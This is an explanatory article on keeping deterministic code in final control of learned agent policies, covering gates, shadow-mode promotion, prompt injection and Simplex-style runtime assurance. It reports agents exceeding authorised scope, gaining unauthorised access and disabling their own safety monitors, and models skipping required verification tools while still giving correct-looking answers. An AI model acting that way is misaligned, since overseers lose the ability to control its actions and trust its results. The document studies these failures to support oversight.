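# Deterministic control over learned policies in agent systems, and the use of shadow mode before promotion

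## What it means for fixed rules to keep the final say

An AI agent is a program that acts on other systems as well as producing text. It might look up an order, edit a file or issue a refund. Many agents contain a component that has learned from data how to choose such actions, but their operators leave the final decision to ordinary code that programmers write and test before release. The learned component starts as an observer. It receives the same cases as the code, and the system logs what the component would have done. Operators let it act only after an evaluation, usually on a narrow range of cases at first. Control engineers have worked this way for decades, and builders of agents based on large language models (programs trained on very large amounts of text to continue it) widely adopted this approach in 2025 and 2026. Their terms for it come from several older fields and vary.

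### One refund request

An imaginary retailer uses a support agent to handle refund requests. The agent can refund, refuse, ask for evidence, or pass the request to a person. Fixed rules currently determine the action, and the agent follows the first rule that applies. It passes orders above 500 dollars to a person, refuses requests made more than 30 days after delivery, asks for evidence when a customer reports damage without a photograph, and refunds all other requests. The retailer has also trained a model on two years of past requests and wants to know whether it chooses better than the rules do.

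Twelve days after delivery, a customer reports that a 180-dollar coffee grinder arrived cracked. She picks "arrived damaged" from a list and adds a short message but no photograph. Software fetches the price and delivery date from the order database and passes the fields to the rules. The price and date pass, but the rules also require a photograph, so the agent asks her for one. Meanwhile, the trained model receives the same fields, plus her message and purchase history, and chooses "refund". The software logs this choice but does not act on it. The log entry also records the fields, the action taken, and the versions of the rules and the model. The next day she sends a photograph, the software runs the rules again with that field changed, and the agent refunds her 180 dollars.

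The trained model here is a *learned policy*, a component trained from data or reward that maps a situation to an action. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *From Network Automation to Trustworthy Autonomous Networking in the LLM Era*, use the term in much the same way and distinguish it from hand-written rules that fire at a threshold. A language model that picks tool calls, which are structured requests for other software to do something, is also a learned policy. The version the retailer is evaluating is the *candidate*. The candidate chose "refund" where the rules chose "ask for evidence". This is a *disagreement*, a case in which the candidate would have acted differently from the controller in charge.

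The rules and the code that runs them form the *deterministic controller*. It gives the same decision whenever the input and stored state are the same, and the system carries out that decision. If the retailer allowed each customer three refunds a year, two identical requests could get different decisions because the customer's refund count had changed. The controller would still be deterministic, because restoring the old count would produce the old decision. The log therefore needs to include the version of the rules and any other data they used.

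The guarantee also covers only what happens after the structured fields are filled in. If a language model read the customer's message and filled in "arrived damaged" itself, the same message might produce different fields on different days, and the deterministic rules could then reach different decisions. *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (2026) describes how this variation grows in agents, where each model output feeds later decisions and tool calls, so repeated runs can take different paths.

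So far the controller has had no proposal to judge. Once the retailer lets the candidate propose actions that might really happen, the controller has two jobs. Its *gate* allows or denies each proposed action by applying a *rule set*, the written authorisation rules. Its *fallback controller* acts when the gate denies a proposal, when the learned policy fails, or when the operators do not trust it. Say the candidate proposes to refund a 640-dollar television. The gate denies that because of the 500-dollar limit, and the fallback controller, here simply the old rules, sends the request to a person. If the order database is down and the gate cannot find the price, a gate that *fails closed* denies the refund too. (Many products call the rule set a "policy", which invites confusion with the learned kind.)

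The *control plane*, which is broader than any of these, is the part of a system that decides what may run and under which rules, separate from the part that does the work. For the retailer, it would include the list of approved candidate versions, the current rule set, the permissions of staff who may change the 500-dollar limit, and the setting that keeps the candidate from acting. IBM, which sells such systems, gives an example in its explainer *What is an agent control plane?* When a customer raises a billing problem in a chat, the control plane routes it to a billing agent, restricts which account data that agent can reach, and logs the exchange.

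A control plane does not have to be deterministic, but *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (Madatha, 2026) argues that every control should be ordinary testable code, such as file fingerprints, pattern matching and a fixed sequence of stages, because one unpredictable component is poorly suited to checking another. Code checks permissions and blocks listed commands before anything runs. Even in this design, though, the record that ties each requirement to a file and a test depends on the agent's cooperation, and an auditor can only check it afterwards.

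*Model-Native Computing Architecture* (Lin, Pao and colleagues, 2026) traces a request through Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A programmer asks the agent to restructure a function. Code checks that the directory lies inside the project, loads the project's memory file, checks whether each file change needs the user's approval, and writes the result to an audit record. The model writes the new function but cannot save it by itself. The paper compares this to an operating system, where programs can make any request but the kernel, the core that controls the hardware, controls which requests are carried out. It also classes splitting the request into subtasks as a deterministic step, which seems questionable, since interpreting a free-text request is normally the model's work. The paper is a conceptual survey without experiments, so it illustrates the design but does not test it.

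### Repeatable does not mean correct

A deterministic controller can still have bad rules. If a programmer types 5,000 where the limit should be 500, the controller will consistently approve refunds that it should reject. Because the controller is deterministic, a tester can find the mistake before release, and once someone corrects it, the same case stays correct until the rules change again.

*Policy-as-Skill* (Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya, 2026) tested a language model on 600 tasks about organisational rules. The tasks were answering questions about the rules, checking compliance, classifying risk and spotting conflicts between documents. The study then added a deterministic controller that could replace the model's decisions, and it changed 401 of them. Of these changes, 181 corrected a wrong answer, 137 made a right answer wrong, and 83 replaced one wrong answer with another.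 The net gain was 44 correct answers, or 7.3 percentage points.

Even that gain comes from one kind of task. Accuracy rose by 59.3 points on conflict detection, where the correct answer was always "needs review" and the controller had strong rules for escalating conflicts. It fell by 23.3 points on risk classification. Excluding the conflict tasks, the system scored 58.2% without the controller and 48.2% with it. The evidence is modest because the documents were synthetic or simplified and a single expert labelled the answers. But the researchers had already studied the same 600 tasks while developing the controller, which should have improved its results if anything, and it still lowered accuracy on the risk tasks.

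Mohsenzadegan and colleagues conclude that deterministic logic belongs where someone can state the rule precisely, as with an explicit prohibition or a missing document. The 500-dollar limit is such a rule. No one can state a precise rule for judging whether a customer's account of a cracked grinder is believable, and a hand-written one might well be consistently bad.

### Never acting, and acting until overruled

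People use "deterministic code has the final say" for two designs that give the learned policy very different amounts of influence.

In the current refund desk, the controller reads each case and picks the action, and the learned policy never acts. In the other design, the learned policy picks an action, which goes ahead unless a gate or fallback controller overrules it. *Organizational Control Layer* (2026) uses this second design. Agent modules propose actions, and a control layer executes the safe ones, sends unsafe or incomplete ones back for revision or up to a higher authority, and records what happened. Reinforcement learning, where a program learns from reward by trial and error, has an older version called a shield, which blocks actions that would violate a safety specification. In the experiments of *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022),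 only the shielded agents always met their safety specification.

In both designs, code has *final authority*, meaning it determines which action reaches the outside world, whatever other components propose. But a gate only sets limits, and the learned policy makes every choice within them. A candidate policy that refunded every 499-dollar order, whether or not the claim was honest, would never reach the retailer's limit. If the gate denied two proposals in a hundred, the learned policy would still decide the other ninety-eight. It is therefore useful to ask which component of a system "under deterministic control" chooses the action when no rule blocks it.

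"Shadow mode" normally means that the system logs the candidate's choices without acting on them. *Stepping Out of the Shadows* (Gassert and Althoff, 2024) instead uses the term for a training method in which the learned agent takes control in some situations.

### The steps of authority

A model can have several levels of authority between running on a researcher's computer and paying out money. The table lists these levels for the refund desk. *Promotion* is a recorded change that gives a candidate more authority, and *demotion* is one that takes authority away.

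| Step | What the candidate receives | Whose choice takes effect | What the log holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research mode | Stored or simulated requests | Nobody's, since no live customer is involved | The candidate's choices beside past decisions and their results |
| Shadow mode | Live requests | The deterministic controller's | Both choices, with each disagreement |
| Advice | Live requests | That of a support worker, or of the controller, with the candidate's suggestion to hand | The suggestion and the final decision |
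| Canary | A small share of live requests | The candidate's on that share if the gate allows it; the controller's on the rest | Proposals, gate decisions, results and any automatic withdrawal |
| Authority within fixed limits | All live requests of the agreed kinds | The candidate's inside the limits; the fallback controller's outside them | The same items, plus every change to the limits |

Moving from shadow mode to advice is probably a bigger step than it looks. *Shadow to Autopilot* (tianpan.co, 2026), a practitioner's essay, describes a four-step ladder in which shadow mode has zero impact on users and an advisory stage comes directly after it. In the advisory stage, the candidate still cannot issue refunds, but it can influence the person or code that does. A support worker who sees "refund" beside the grinder request may agree more readily than she would have unprompted, which makes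 her decision a less independent check on the candidate. The candidate also gains influence if the retailer adds a rule that skips the photograph whenever the candidate's confidence is high, even though the rules still decide.

A *canary* is the first step at which the candidate's own choices reach customers. They take effect on a small share of live cases, and the system withdraws them automatically if results cross set limits. *Shadow Mode for Agentic AI* (2026), also by a practitioner, recommends restricting the range of actions as well as the traffic, and widening the share only after a sustained stable period. The retailer might start with one request in a hundred, on orders below 50 dollars, and leave refusals to the rules. The 640-dollar television would still go to a person, even at the last step in the table, because the gate and its limit stay in place after promotion.

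The AWS guidance *AGENTOPS03-BP02 Implement CI/CD pipelines tailored to agentic system deployment* gives similar advice and adds that teams should rehearse returning to the old version before they need to. AWS also uses "gate" for an evaluation that blocks the release of a new version. A careful system would have both this kind of gate and the kind that blocks a single refund.

Zhang and colleagues use a different scale, with five levels of delegation: manual operation, human approval of each action, routine work within guardrails, wider scope under constraints, and a network that governs itself. Shadow mode has no level of its own because the scale ranks systems by the authority they hold, and a shadow candidate holds none. They rate how a system reasons on a separate scale, and a system can rank higher on one without ranking higher on the other. For example, B4, Google's controller for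 steering traffic between its data centres, relies on explicit optimisation and carries out its own decisions within a set scope, while an assistant built on a language model may draw on far broader knowledge to draft a network change and still wait for someone else to commit it. A candidate's skill is therefore a reason to consider promoting it, but does not itself give it any authority. Zhang and colleagues add that rollback and escalation limit the damage a system can do but cannot make up for an inadequate controller.

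### Where the arrangement comes from

The parts have separate origins. *The Road to SDN*, a history of programmable networks by Feamster, Rexford and Zegura, reports that early telephone networks already separated the control plane, which decides how to handle traffic, from the data plane, which forwards it. It dates the main effort to separate the two in internet equipment to roughly 2001 to 2007, while *Software-Defined Networking (SDN)*, by Haleplidis, Pentikousis and colleagues (2015), points to extensive discussion of the idea before 1998. Process control and aviation contributed the backup controller, a simple and well-understood one that stands ready to take over from a more capable one, as in the Simplex architecture of the 1990s. Web engineers contributed mirrored traffic, in which they copy live requests to a new version of a service and discard its replies. This is shadow mode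 without the learning. The networking terms have changed somewhat in their application to agents. Haleplidis and colleagues assign monitoring and configuration to a separate management plane, whereas IBM puts them in the control plane. A router's data plane follows the forwarding table it has received, but an agent in IBM's "data plane" still has choices to make, so rules sent in advance are not enough and some code has to check the action when the agent tries to take it.

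## Why engineers keep the final decision out of the learned policy

Microsoft publishes a toolkit that checks an agent's actions before the agent takes them. Microsoft's short design record *ADR 0004* (2026) explains why no language model takes part in that check. The toolkit applies rules from plain data files, or rules written in Rego or Cedar, two languages for authorisation rules. The developers wanted a check that people can test and audit and that fails safely. They thought such a check cannot depend on "model mood, prompt quality, or external inference availability" (whether an outside provider's model is running).

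Engineers also acknowledge that rules cannot interpret free text as a model can, so any nuanced reading has to happen elsewhere, such as when people draft the rules or review the results of a shadow run. At the hypothetical refund desk, the gate would never process the customer's message about her cracked coffee grinder.

Microsoft asserts these benefits without measuring them, and some are much stronger than others. It also leaves out one of the better reasons for a fixed gate, its resistance to instructions hidden in the input.

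### Tests that give the same answer twice

A programmer can write a test that checks whether the system refers a case to a person when it involves a $640 television delivered twelve days earlier. Once the rules pass that test, any later failure means somebody changed something.

When a component's output can vary on the same input, passing a test once doesn't show that it will pass again. Suppose a model given the same request wrongly refunds a television once in 50 attempts, on average. A single test run would miss the fault 98% of the time, and 20 independent runs would all miss it about two-thirds of the time. A tester would need 149 runs of that one case to have a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once.

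The usual reply is to set the model's temperature to zero. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives every possible next token a score z, and the software converts the scores into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z(i) / T) / Σ exp(z(j) / T)

T is the temperature. If two tokens have scores of 2 and 1, the first has a 73% chance at T = 1 and a chance above 99.99% at T = 0.1. At T = 0, the software picks the token with the highest score, so the same prompt should always produce the same text.

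Even with random sampling turned off, a language model often gives different outputs for the same input. *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* names numerical effects and dynamic batching as two causes. In dynamic batching, a provider groups incoming requests and computes them together. Computers round as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and the grouping can change the order. The difference is normally too small to matter, but it can change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks, and everything the model writes afterwards builds on that token. In an agent, that token might be part of a tool's name or an amount of money.

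Engineers may well fix this. The same paper cites two projects, LLM-42 and CoRun, that tackle these causes inside the software that runs the model. But a perfectly repeatable model would still lack most of what Microsoft wants from a gate. A tester who knew its answer to "the grinder arrived cracked" could not be sure of its answer to "the grinder came broken". The model would stop working when the provider's service stopped. Its answers could also change when someone replaced it with a newer version. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) reports that some teams keep old models running beside new ones because upgrades break their agents.

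Surrounding a model with fixed structure does not automatically make it repeatable either. *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* summarises Dhage's experiment on repeated agent runs in regulated tasks. Restricting the order of steps, forcing the choice of tool and validating the output had mixed effects. Most configurations became fully repeatable only when code also checked the format of the agent's plan before any tool ran.

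### Records that someone can replay

If a customer complains that the agent treated her unfairly, an auditor can re-run the logged case and get the same decision, along with the rule that produced it.

An auditor may not be able to re-run a decision made with a hosted language model, since the provider may have retired the version in question. A system that includes a model can still be auditable. *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* argues that an auditor needs the state the process started from, the result, and the basis on which the process accepted that result, but not an identical re-run. Two runs count as equivalent if they agree on every property that later steps use, even if their wording differs.

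Once the system has logged a model's proposal, an auditor can rerun the gate on it and get exactly the same decision. The rerun shows why the gate allowed a refund. To learn why the model proposed the refund, the auditor has only the model's own explanation, which may be wrong.

Schabert and Peters (2026), in *One Step at a Time*, measured how often models reach a correct answer without following the procedure. They used SOP-Bench, a benchmark of written business procedures with simulated tools, and recorded the tool calls of four open-weight models (whose trained parameters anyone can download) over 15,475 trials. In one condition, the model received the whole procedure in its prompt and worked through it alone. In the other, a server gave the model one step at a time and released the next only after the model reported finishing the current one.

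One set of 90 tasks imitates a bank's identity checks on business customers. With the procedure in the prompt, between 31% and 49% of each model's correct answers came from trials in which the model had bypassed the required verification tools. Kimi K2.5, ranked by the study as the most capable of the four models, gave 71 correct answers and bypassed the tools in 34 of them. Grading only the answers would have made all 71 look like successes. Schabert and Peters describe these trials as using none of the tools, but their measure includes any trial that used fewer than half of the expected tools, so some models may have made one or two calls.

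Releasing the steps one at a time cut the share to between 0 and 8%. Part of that drop is built into the design, because a model cannot finish without reporting each step. Correct answers across the four models also fell, from 259 to 178 out of 360, but the number backed by at least half of the expected tools rose from 147 to 175. Nearly all the lost answers were therefore ones that the procedure had not produced. A bank that must show a regulator that it ran the checks would probably accept that loss, but a company that only wants its incoming complaints sorted correctly might not.

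The identity checks were the worst case. Across all twelve sets of tasks, models answered correctly but bypassed the tools in 2.1 to 4.5% of trials when the procedure was in the prompt, and in 0.2 to 0.3% when steps were released one at a time. The measure required only half the expected tools and ignored the order of the calls and what the model did with the results. When Schabert and Peters required every expected tool, two of the more capable models followed the procedure slightly less often under step-by-step release (84% against 87%, and 83% against 89%). The study is therefore good evidence that a model can answer correctly without running the checks, but weaker evidence that releasing steps one at a time makes a capable model complete every step.

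Predictability is harder to judge from the same data. The smallest model, Ministral 3 8B, averaged 20 different tool-call sequences per set of tasks when it had the whole procedure in its prompt. Schabert and Peters present this as a problem for any supervisor trying to predict the agent's next step. But they ran each task only once, so some of the variety must come from differences between the tasks. They also left the temperature at the provider's default.

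### Instructions hidden in the input

A language model receives its operator's instructions and a customer's message as one stream of text, and it can mistake one for the other. A customer could exploit this by telling the agent to ignore the refund limit, an attack security researchers call prompt injection. Training makes models less likely to obey such instructions, but the operator cannot anticipate every wording that might work.

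The 500-dollar rule reads a price from the order database and never reads the message, so no wording in the message can change its result. The argument for this rule would apply even to a model that resisted 9,999 out of 10,000 hidden instructions, because an attacker can keep trying.

A rule protects only against the actions it covers. A hidden instruction could still cause the model to refund a 499-dollar order that it should have flagged. If a model fills in the fields that the rules read, an attacker can target those fields. APPA, a permission system described in *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes*, addresses part of this problem by treating the model as untrusted from the start. Code checks each tool call before it runs, then checks the result before the model can see it.

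### When the model is slow or unavailable

According to Microsoft's documentation, its rules take less than a millisecond to evaluate, while a model-based guard adds a delay of tens to hundreds of milliseconds. This difference hardly matters for many agents. A guard that took 300 milliseconds before each of ten actions would add three seconds to the task, and Pan and colleagues found that 66% of the deployed agents in their survey could take minutes or longer to respond. Speed is a constraint for the minority that must respond immediately, such as agents that hold spoken conversations. Five of the 20 teams the researchers interviewed had such a requirement.

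Availability is a better reason, though a weaker one than it seems. If the gate calls a hosted model and fails closed, an outage at the provider makes it deny everything until the service returns. A gate made of local rules keeps working. But if the same outage stops the learned policy, the gate has no proposals to check, and work continues only if the fallback controller can do the job by itself. The refund desk can return to its old rules and handle requests much as it did before. No set of rules will restructure a programmer's function, so a coding agent's deterministic controller can at most stop safely.

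### Checking every case

The refund rules depend on four yes-or-no facts: whether the order costs more than 500 dollars, whether more than 30 days have passed since delivery, whether the customer reports damage, and whether there is a photograph. Those facts make 16 combinations. Eight go to a person because of the price. Of the other eight, four get a refusal because of the date, one gets a request for evidence, and three get a refund. A tester can check all 16 in a morning, then try orders of exactly 500 dollars and requests on exactly the thirtieth day.

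The exercise can reveal unintended results. For example, if a customer tries to return a 900-dollar sofa 14 months after delivery, the system sends the request to a person instead of refusing it, because it applies the price rule first. The retailer may be happy with that, but it should know that it happens.

No one can check every input to a language model in this way. Even with a vocabulary of only 1,000 words, there are 10^30 possible ten-word messages. The model's parameters also contain no line that corresponds to the 500-dollar limit. Testers can only try a sample of messages and hope the model handles the rest similarly.

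The advantage of being able to check every case shrinks as the rules multiply. Each new yes-or-no fact that the rules depend on doubles the number of combinations. A computer can check the million or so combinations of 20 facts, but not the roughly 10^18 combinations of 60. Engineers can sometimes prove a property of a larger controller mathematically instead of trying every case. Still, the argument is for a small rule set, and it gradually stops applying to an organisation that adds a rule after every incident.

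### What teams do in practice

The best survey evidence on how builders weigh these reasons comes from Pan and colleagues, who interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 practitioners between April and November 2025. They focused on 86 survey responses about systems in pilot or production use.

Sixteen of the 20 teams used structured workflows, in which people set the sequence of tasks in advance. One agent that handles insurance approvals always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks. The model has some freedom within each task but cannot change the sequence. Only one team let its agent explore without such constraints, and it did so in an isolated environment with rigorous automated checks. Of the 60 survey respondents who reported how long their agents run, 68% said their agents take fewer than 10 steps before a person intervenes, and 47% said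 fewer than five.

Some interviewed teams restrict access as well. One agent investigates faults in live computer systems but has read-only access, so it writes a report and an engineer makes any changes.

The builders seem to care most about reliability. When asked for their top priority in development, 38% chose core technical performance, which includes reliability, while 17% chose compliance and 3% governance. The interviewed teams said they used fixed workflows because they needed control and expert oversight, and limited the number of steps because of hard problems, the model's unpredictable planning, and delay. Auditors are prominent in Microsoft's reasoning but appear to matter less to the builders.

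A structured workflow also differs from a deterministic gate. The code decides which task comes next, but a person often decides whether the result is good enough. Among the 31 respondents who described how they evaluate their agents, 74% relied on human checks and 42% used rule-based ones. The interviews suggest that teams rely on people because work such as customer support and compliance requires judgement that simple format checks cannot provide.

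The survey describes what successful teams had in common, but it has no comparison group of teams that removed the constraints. The first interviewees came from the researchers' professional network, and the survey does not include teams whose agents never reached users. Pan and colleagues also warn against reading their percentages as fixed estimates. Models have improved a great deal since 2025, so a survey today might find longer runs, though the reasons the teams gave will probably hold longer than the step counts.

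### Agents that exceeded their authority in 2026

Training does not yet seem reliable enough to replace a separate gate that enforces an agent's limits in code. In 2026 the two companies that have probably invested most in training agents to respect their limits reported that their own agents had acted outside their authorised scope.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for long periods. During limited internal use, the model took actions that its instructions and restrictions ruled out, behaviour that OpenAI's earlier evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access, added safeguards and later restored limited use. It concluded that no fixed set of evaluations can anticipate everything a model will do, so developers also need close monitoring, safeguards that can intervene, and the ability to pause or roll back.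 After a separate incident, in which its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that it had become more urgent to strengthen monitoring, alignment and containment together at every stage of training.

Anthropic's Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment, when it needed several. It adds that "our models are not perfectly aligned". In a later assessment of four such incidents, Anthropic reports that its pre-release audits had not warned of misalignment this severe. It concludes that secure infrastructure is only one of the necessary layers, and that the model should still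 behave well when the others fail.

Neither company would rely on training alone or on external controls alone. The incidents undermine the assumption that a developer can establish a model's good behaviour before release and then stop checking. They do not show how often an ordinary support agent would break its rules, because Anthropic's models were running without the safeguards that accompany its released products, on exercises that asked them to attack a computer system. The company considers the same behaviour unlikely in normal use.

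Simple gates can fail over long runs. OpenAI points out that each action can look acceptable while the sequence leads to something nobody would approve. For example, a gate that judges refunds one at a time would allow twelve $450 refunds to the same customer. A stored count of her refunds would catch this, but only if a programmer had thought to add it.

Partly for this reason, both companies now monitor what agents do over time. Anthropic's monitoring includes classifiers, models that sort inputs into categories, which can block an action before it runs. Microsoft's design would not let a language model make that decision. In Anthropic's tests, its new blocking monitors reliably caught the behaviour from the incidents. A different set of monitors, which reads a model's reasoning after the event, would have missed the most serious incident because the reasoning led the monitor to treat the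 environment as only a simulation. A fixed rule such as a price limit can't be swayed by a model's reasoning, but it also can't detect a new kind of misuse.

These controls work only if the agent cannot change them. CNA's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* reports two cases from October 2026 in which agents switched off or weakened the systems meant to detect their misbehaviour.

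### Where rules do worse

The most serious objection to using fixed rules for the final decision is that they are brittle. They do well on the cases their designers anticipated but can do badly on everything else.

Schabert and Peters excluded one set of warehouse tasks from their main results. In these tasks, a faulty barcode tool gave results that didn't match the answer key in 62 of 150 cases, so an agent that followed the procedure perfectly could score at most 58.7%. One model, DeepSeek V3.2, scored 45% when it received the steps one at a time. With the whole procedure in its prompt, it scored 57%, because it ignored the tool and read the relevant value directly from the input. Schabert and Peters argue that this supports keeping step-by-step records, which revealed the fault. That seems right, but until someone noticed the fault, the agent that followed the procedure gave more wrong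 answers. They accept that enforcing a badly written procedure consistently produces errors.

Results were also worse on procedures with many branches. Averaged over the four models, accuracy backed by tool use fell by 21.6 percentage points on classifying videos and by 14.0 on one version of a referral-fraud task, apparently because a model that saw only the current step could not look ahead. The same measure rose by 39.8 points on detecting falsified web traffic, where the models had often skipped the procedure when they worked alone. Releasing steps one at a time also multiplied the cost by 2.1 to 2.9.

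The *Policy-as-Skill* experiment tests the objection more directly, because its controller could replace the model's decision. The controller improved detection of conflicts between documents but made risk classification worse. Its perfect score on the conflict tasks is less impressive than it sounds, because a single line of code that always returned "needs review" would also have gotten every one right.

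Accuracy also fell on questions about the rules, from 40.7% to 32.0%, though this drop could be due to chance. Accuracy on compliance checks barely changed. The controller lowered macro-F1, a score that weights each possible answer equally regardless of how common it is, from 0.346 to 0.306. It probably gained some of its accuracy by giving the most common answer more often.

Mohsenzadegan and colleagues respond that an organisation should decide for each kind of task whether a controller may overrule the model, and should allow this only where someone can state the rule precisely. For interpretive questions and ambiguous classifications, they would show the model's uncertainty, check its evidence and leave the decision to an accountable person.

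This is a sensible answer, but the experiment did not test it, because the controller was either on or off for all four kinds of task. Picking the better setting for each kind in hindsight would give about 69% accuracy, against 61.2% with the controller always on and 53.8% with it always off. The 69% figure is optimistic because the same tasks were used to pick the settings and to measure accuracy. A fair test would pick the settings first and then measure accuracy on new tasks.

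A precise rule can also miss its purpose. The refund desk's rule about photographs of damage is clear, but a customer who cracked the grinder herself can select "changed my mind" instead of "arrived damaged" and receive her 180 dollars without a photograph. The retailer will find this gap only by comparing the rules with what customers do.

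## How a verified controller takes over from a learned one

The refund desk's gate can check each request separately, because paying one customer rarely stops the retailer from refusing the next. With a moving machine, an action that breaks no rule now can make a crash two seconds later unavoidable, so a gate that acts only after a rule is broken will act too late. Control engineers therefore check whether a controller they trust could still keep the machine safe after the proposed action.

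### The Simplex architecture

Lui Sha and colleagues developed the Simplex architecture so that engineers could run new control software on a machine without trusting it. It has three components. The high-performance controller, today often a learned policy, does the job well, but nobody has verified it, that is, shown by proof or exhaustive testing that it meets its safety requirements. The fallback controller is simpler and usually performs less well, but engineers have verified it. The decision module checks the machine's state at regular intervals and decides which controller acts until the next check.

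Musau, Hamilton and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability*, compare this takeover to a driving instructor's car with two steering wheels and two sets of brakes. The learned controller is the student, and it may drive as long as the verified controller, the instructor, can still intervene. Never letting the student drive would be perfectly safe but would make the student useless, so the difficulty is in switching to the verified controller as late as safety permits.

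How late the fallback controller can take over depends on the *recoverable region*, the set of states from which it can still keep the system safe from then on. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) calls this the safe set and gives the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. The car's state is allowed because it has not hit anything, but it is not recoverable because the car cannot stop in two feet.

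The decision module allows a proposed action only if every state the action can lead to by the next check is recoverable. Otherwise, the fallback controller acts.

This rule keeps the system safe indefinitely, provided that the system starts in a recoverable state. If the module allows the proposal, the rule ensures that the next state is recoverable. If the module refuses, the fallback acts, and it can still keep the system safe from the next state. The same reasoning applies at every later check.

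The safety argument does not depend on any property of the learned policy. Hobbs and colleagues point out that engineers can change the high-performance controller without repeating the safety verification, which is a large advantage when that controller is a model retrained every month. They add that engineers should still have some confidence in the high-performance controller.

### When a car has to start braking

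Imagine a car travelling at 20 m/s towards a stationary obstacle. Its fallback controller does nothing except brake at 5 m/s². A car at speed v that brakes at a rate b needs a distance of v²/(2b) to stop, so this one needs 400/10 = 40 m. Its state is recoverable if the distance d to the obstacle satisfies

d ≥ v² / (2b)

It would still be a mistake to switch at 40 m. The decision module checks every 0.1 s, and between checks the learned controller may accelerate at 2 m/s². In that time the car could travel 2.01 m and reach 20.2 m/s, from which it needs 40.80 m to stop. With a for the proposed acceleration and t for the time between checks, the module should allow the proposal only if

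d ≥ vt + ½at² + (v + at)² / (2b)

For this car the right-hand side is 2.01 + 40.80, or about 42.8 m. At 43 m the learned controller may accelerate for another tenth of a second, but at 42.5 m the brakes come on.

The recoverable region depends on the fallback as well as the car. If the fallback braked at only 2.5 m/s² for comfort, the car would need 80 m to stop from 20 m/s, and the fallback would have to take over from the learned controller much sooner. A better fallback therefore lets the learned controller stay in control in more states.

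Few machines have a recoverable region simple enough to write as a one-line formula. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish two methods for the rest. Engineers can compute the region in advance and store it, which makes each check quick but becomes impractical for machines with many variables. Or the decision module can simulate the fallback at each check to test whether the machine ends up somewhere safe. For the car, it would simulate the 0.1 s of acceleration and then about four seconds of braking, and confirm that the car stops short of the obstacle. A stationary car stays safe, so the simulation can end there. A fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in the air, so its simulation might end with the aircraft flying a circle that it can repeat without hitting anything. Longer simulations give the learned controller more freedom, but their predictions become less accurate.

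### A system in service: Auto GCAS

US fighter aircraft carry a system of this kind, though it overrides a human pilot rather than a learned controller. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) compares the aircraft's position with a digital map of the terrain. According to the US Air Force Research Laboratory, which developed it with Lockheed Martin, the system uses GPS and starts a recovery at the last instant. The software predicts the aircraft's path if recovery began now, and takes over when that path comes within a safety buffer of the ground. On the F-16, it always recovers by rolling until the wings are level and then pulling up at 5g.

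In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9g. Hobbs and colleagues describe how his F-16 fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds while his instructor shouted at him over the radio to recover. As the instructor called for the third time, Auto GCAS rolled the aircraft level and pulled it up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

Much of the design work went into keeping the system from interfering with pilots. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various angles and speeds and pulled up when they felt they had to. From their timing, the designers concluded that an automatic recovery with less than 1.5 seconds to spare would not feel like a nuisance. One pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. The requirements ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere"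 above preventing collisions. For example, Auto GCAS must not start a recovery during landing or aerial refuelling, and the pilot can interrupt a recovery or turn the whole system off. A conscious pilot therefore keeps final authority, which passes to the code only if the pilot does not use it.

The Air Force's Air Combat Command reports that testing ended in 2010 after 103 flights and 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure. If those recoveries were independent and typical of real ones, the true failure rate is probably below 0.2%. By 2016 more than 600 F-16s had the software, and it had saved four pilots. Asia Times later quoted an Air Force spokesman's count of ten lives saved in F-16s. The Air Force began using the system on the F-35 in 2019. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet* describes an F-22 that the system reportedly saved in Alaska in June 2020. Air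 Education and Training Command's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026) shows technicians servicing components of the F-16 version in March 2026, so that version remains in use.

These counts cover only successes, so they do not give a success rate in service. That would also require the number of crashes Auto GCAS failed to prevent and the number of times it took over needlessly. The counts are still good evidence that a simple, verified manoeuvre can take over from a far more capable controller in an emergency. They are weaker evidence about learned policies, because a trained pilot seldom flies at the ground by mistake, while a poorly trained policy might reach the edge of the recoverable region every few minutes.

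### What engineers have to verify

Classical Simplex requires a verified fallback controller, which is often the hardest part to build. Later designs reduce that burden or intervene less abruptly, but each depends on something else being correct.

| Design | What happens to a proposal that fails the check | What engineers must verify in advance | Work at each check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical Simplex | The fallback controller takes over | The fallback, its recoverable region and the decision module | Small if the region is stored; larger if the module simulates the fallback |
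| Black-Box Simplex | The system follows the last plan that passed | The decision module and one safe starting plan | Simulate a complete plan |
| Shield | The learned policy chooses among the remaining actions | The list of safe actions in each state, and that it is never empty | Look up or compute the safe actions |
| Minimal-change filter | The filter substitutes the closest safe action | The boundary of the safe region, and that a safe action always exists within the machine's limits | Solve a small optimisation problem |

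All four also depend on a model of how the machine responds to commands.

Classical Simplex has the clearest route to official approval. Hobbs and colleagues report that the standards body ASTM has published a standard for this kind of design in unmanned aircraft. But *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) explains that engineers have a standard method for deriving a verified fallback only when the equations of motion and the safety limits are linear. For most other machines, they have no direct method.

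### Black-Box Simplex: checking the plan instead of the planner

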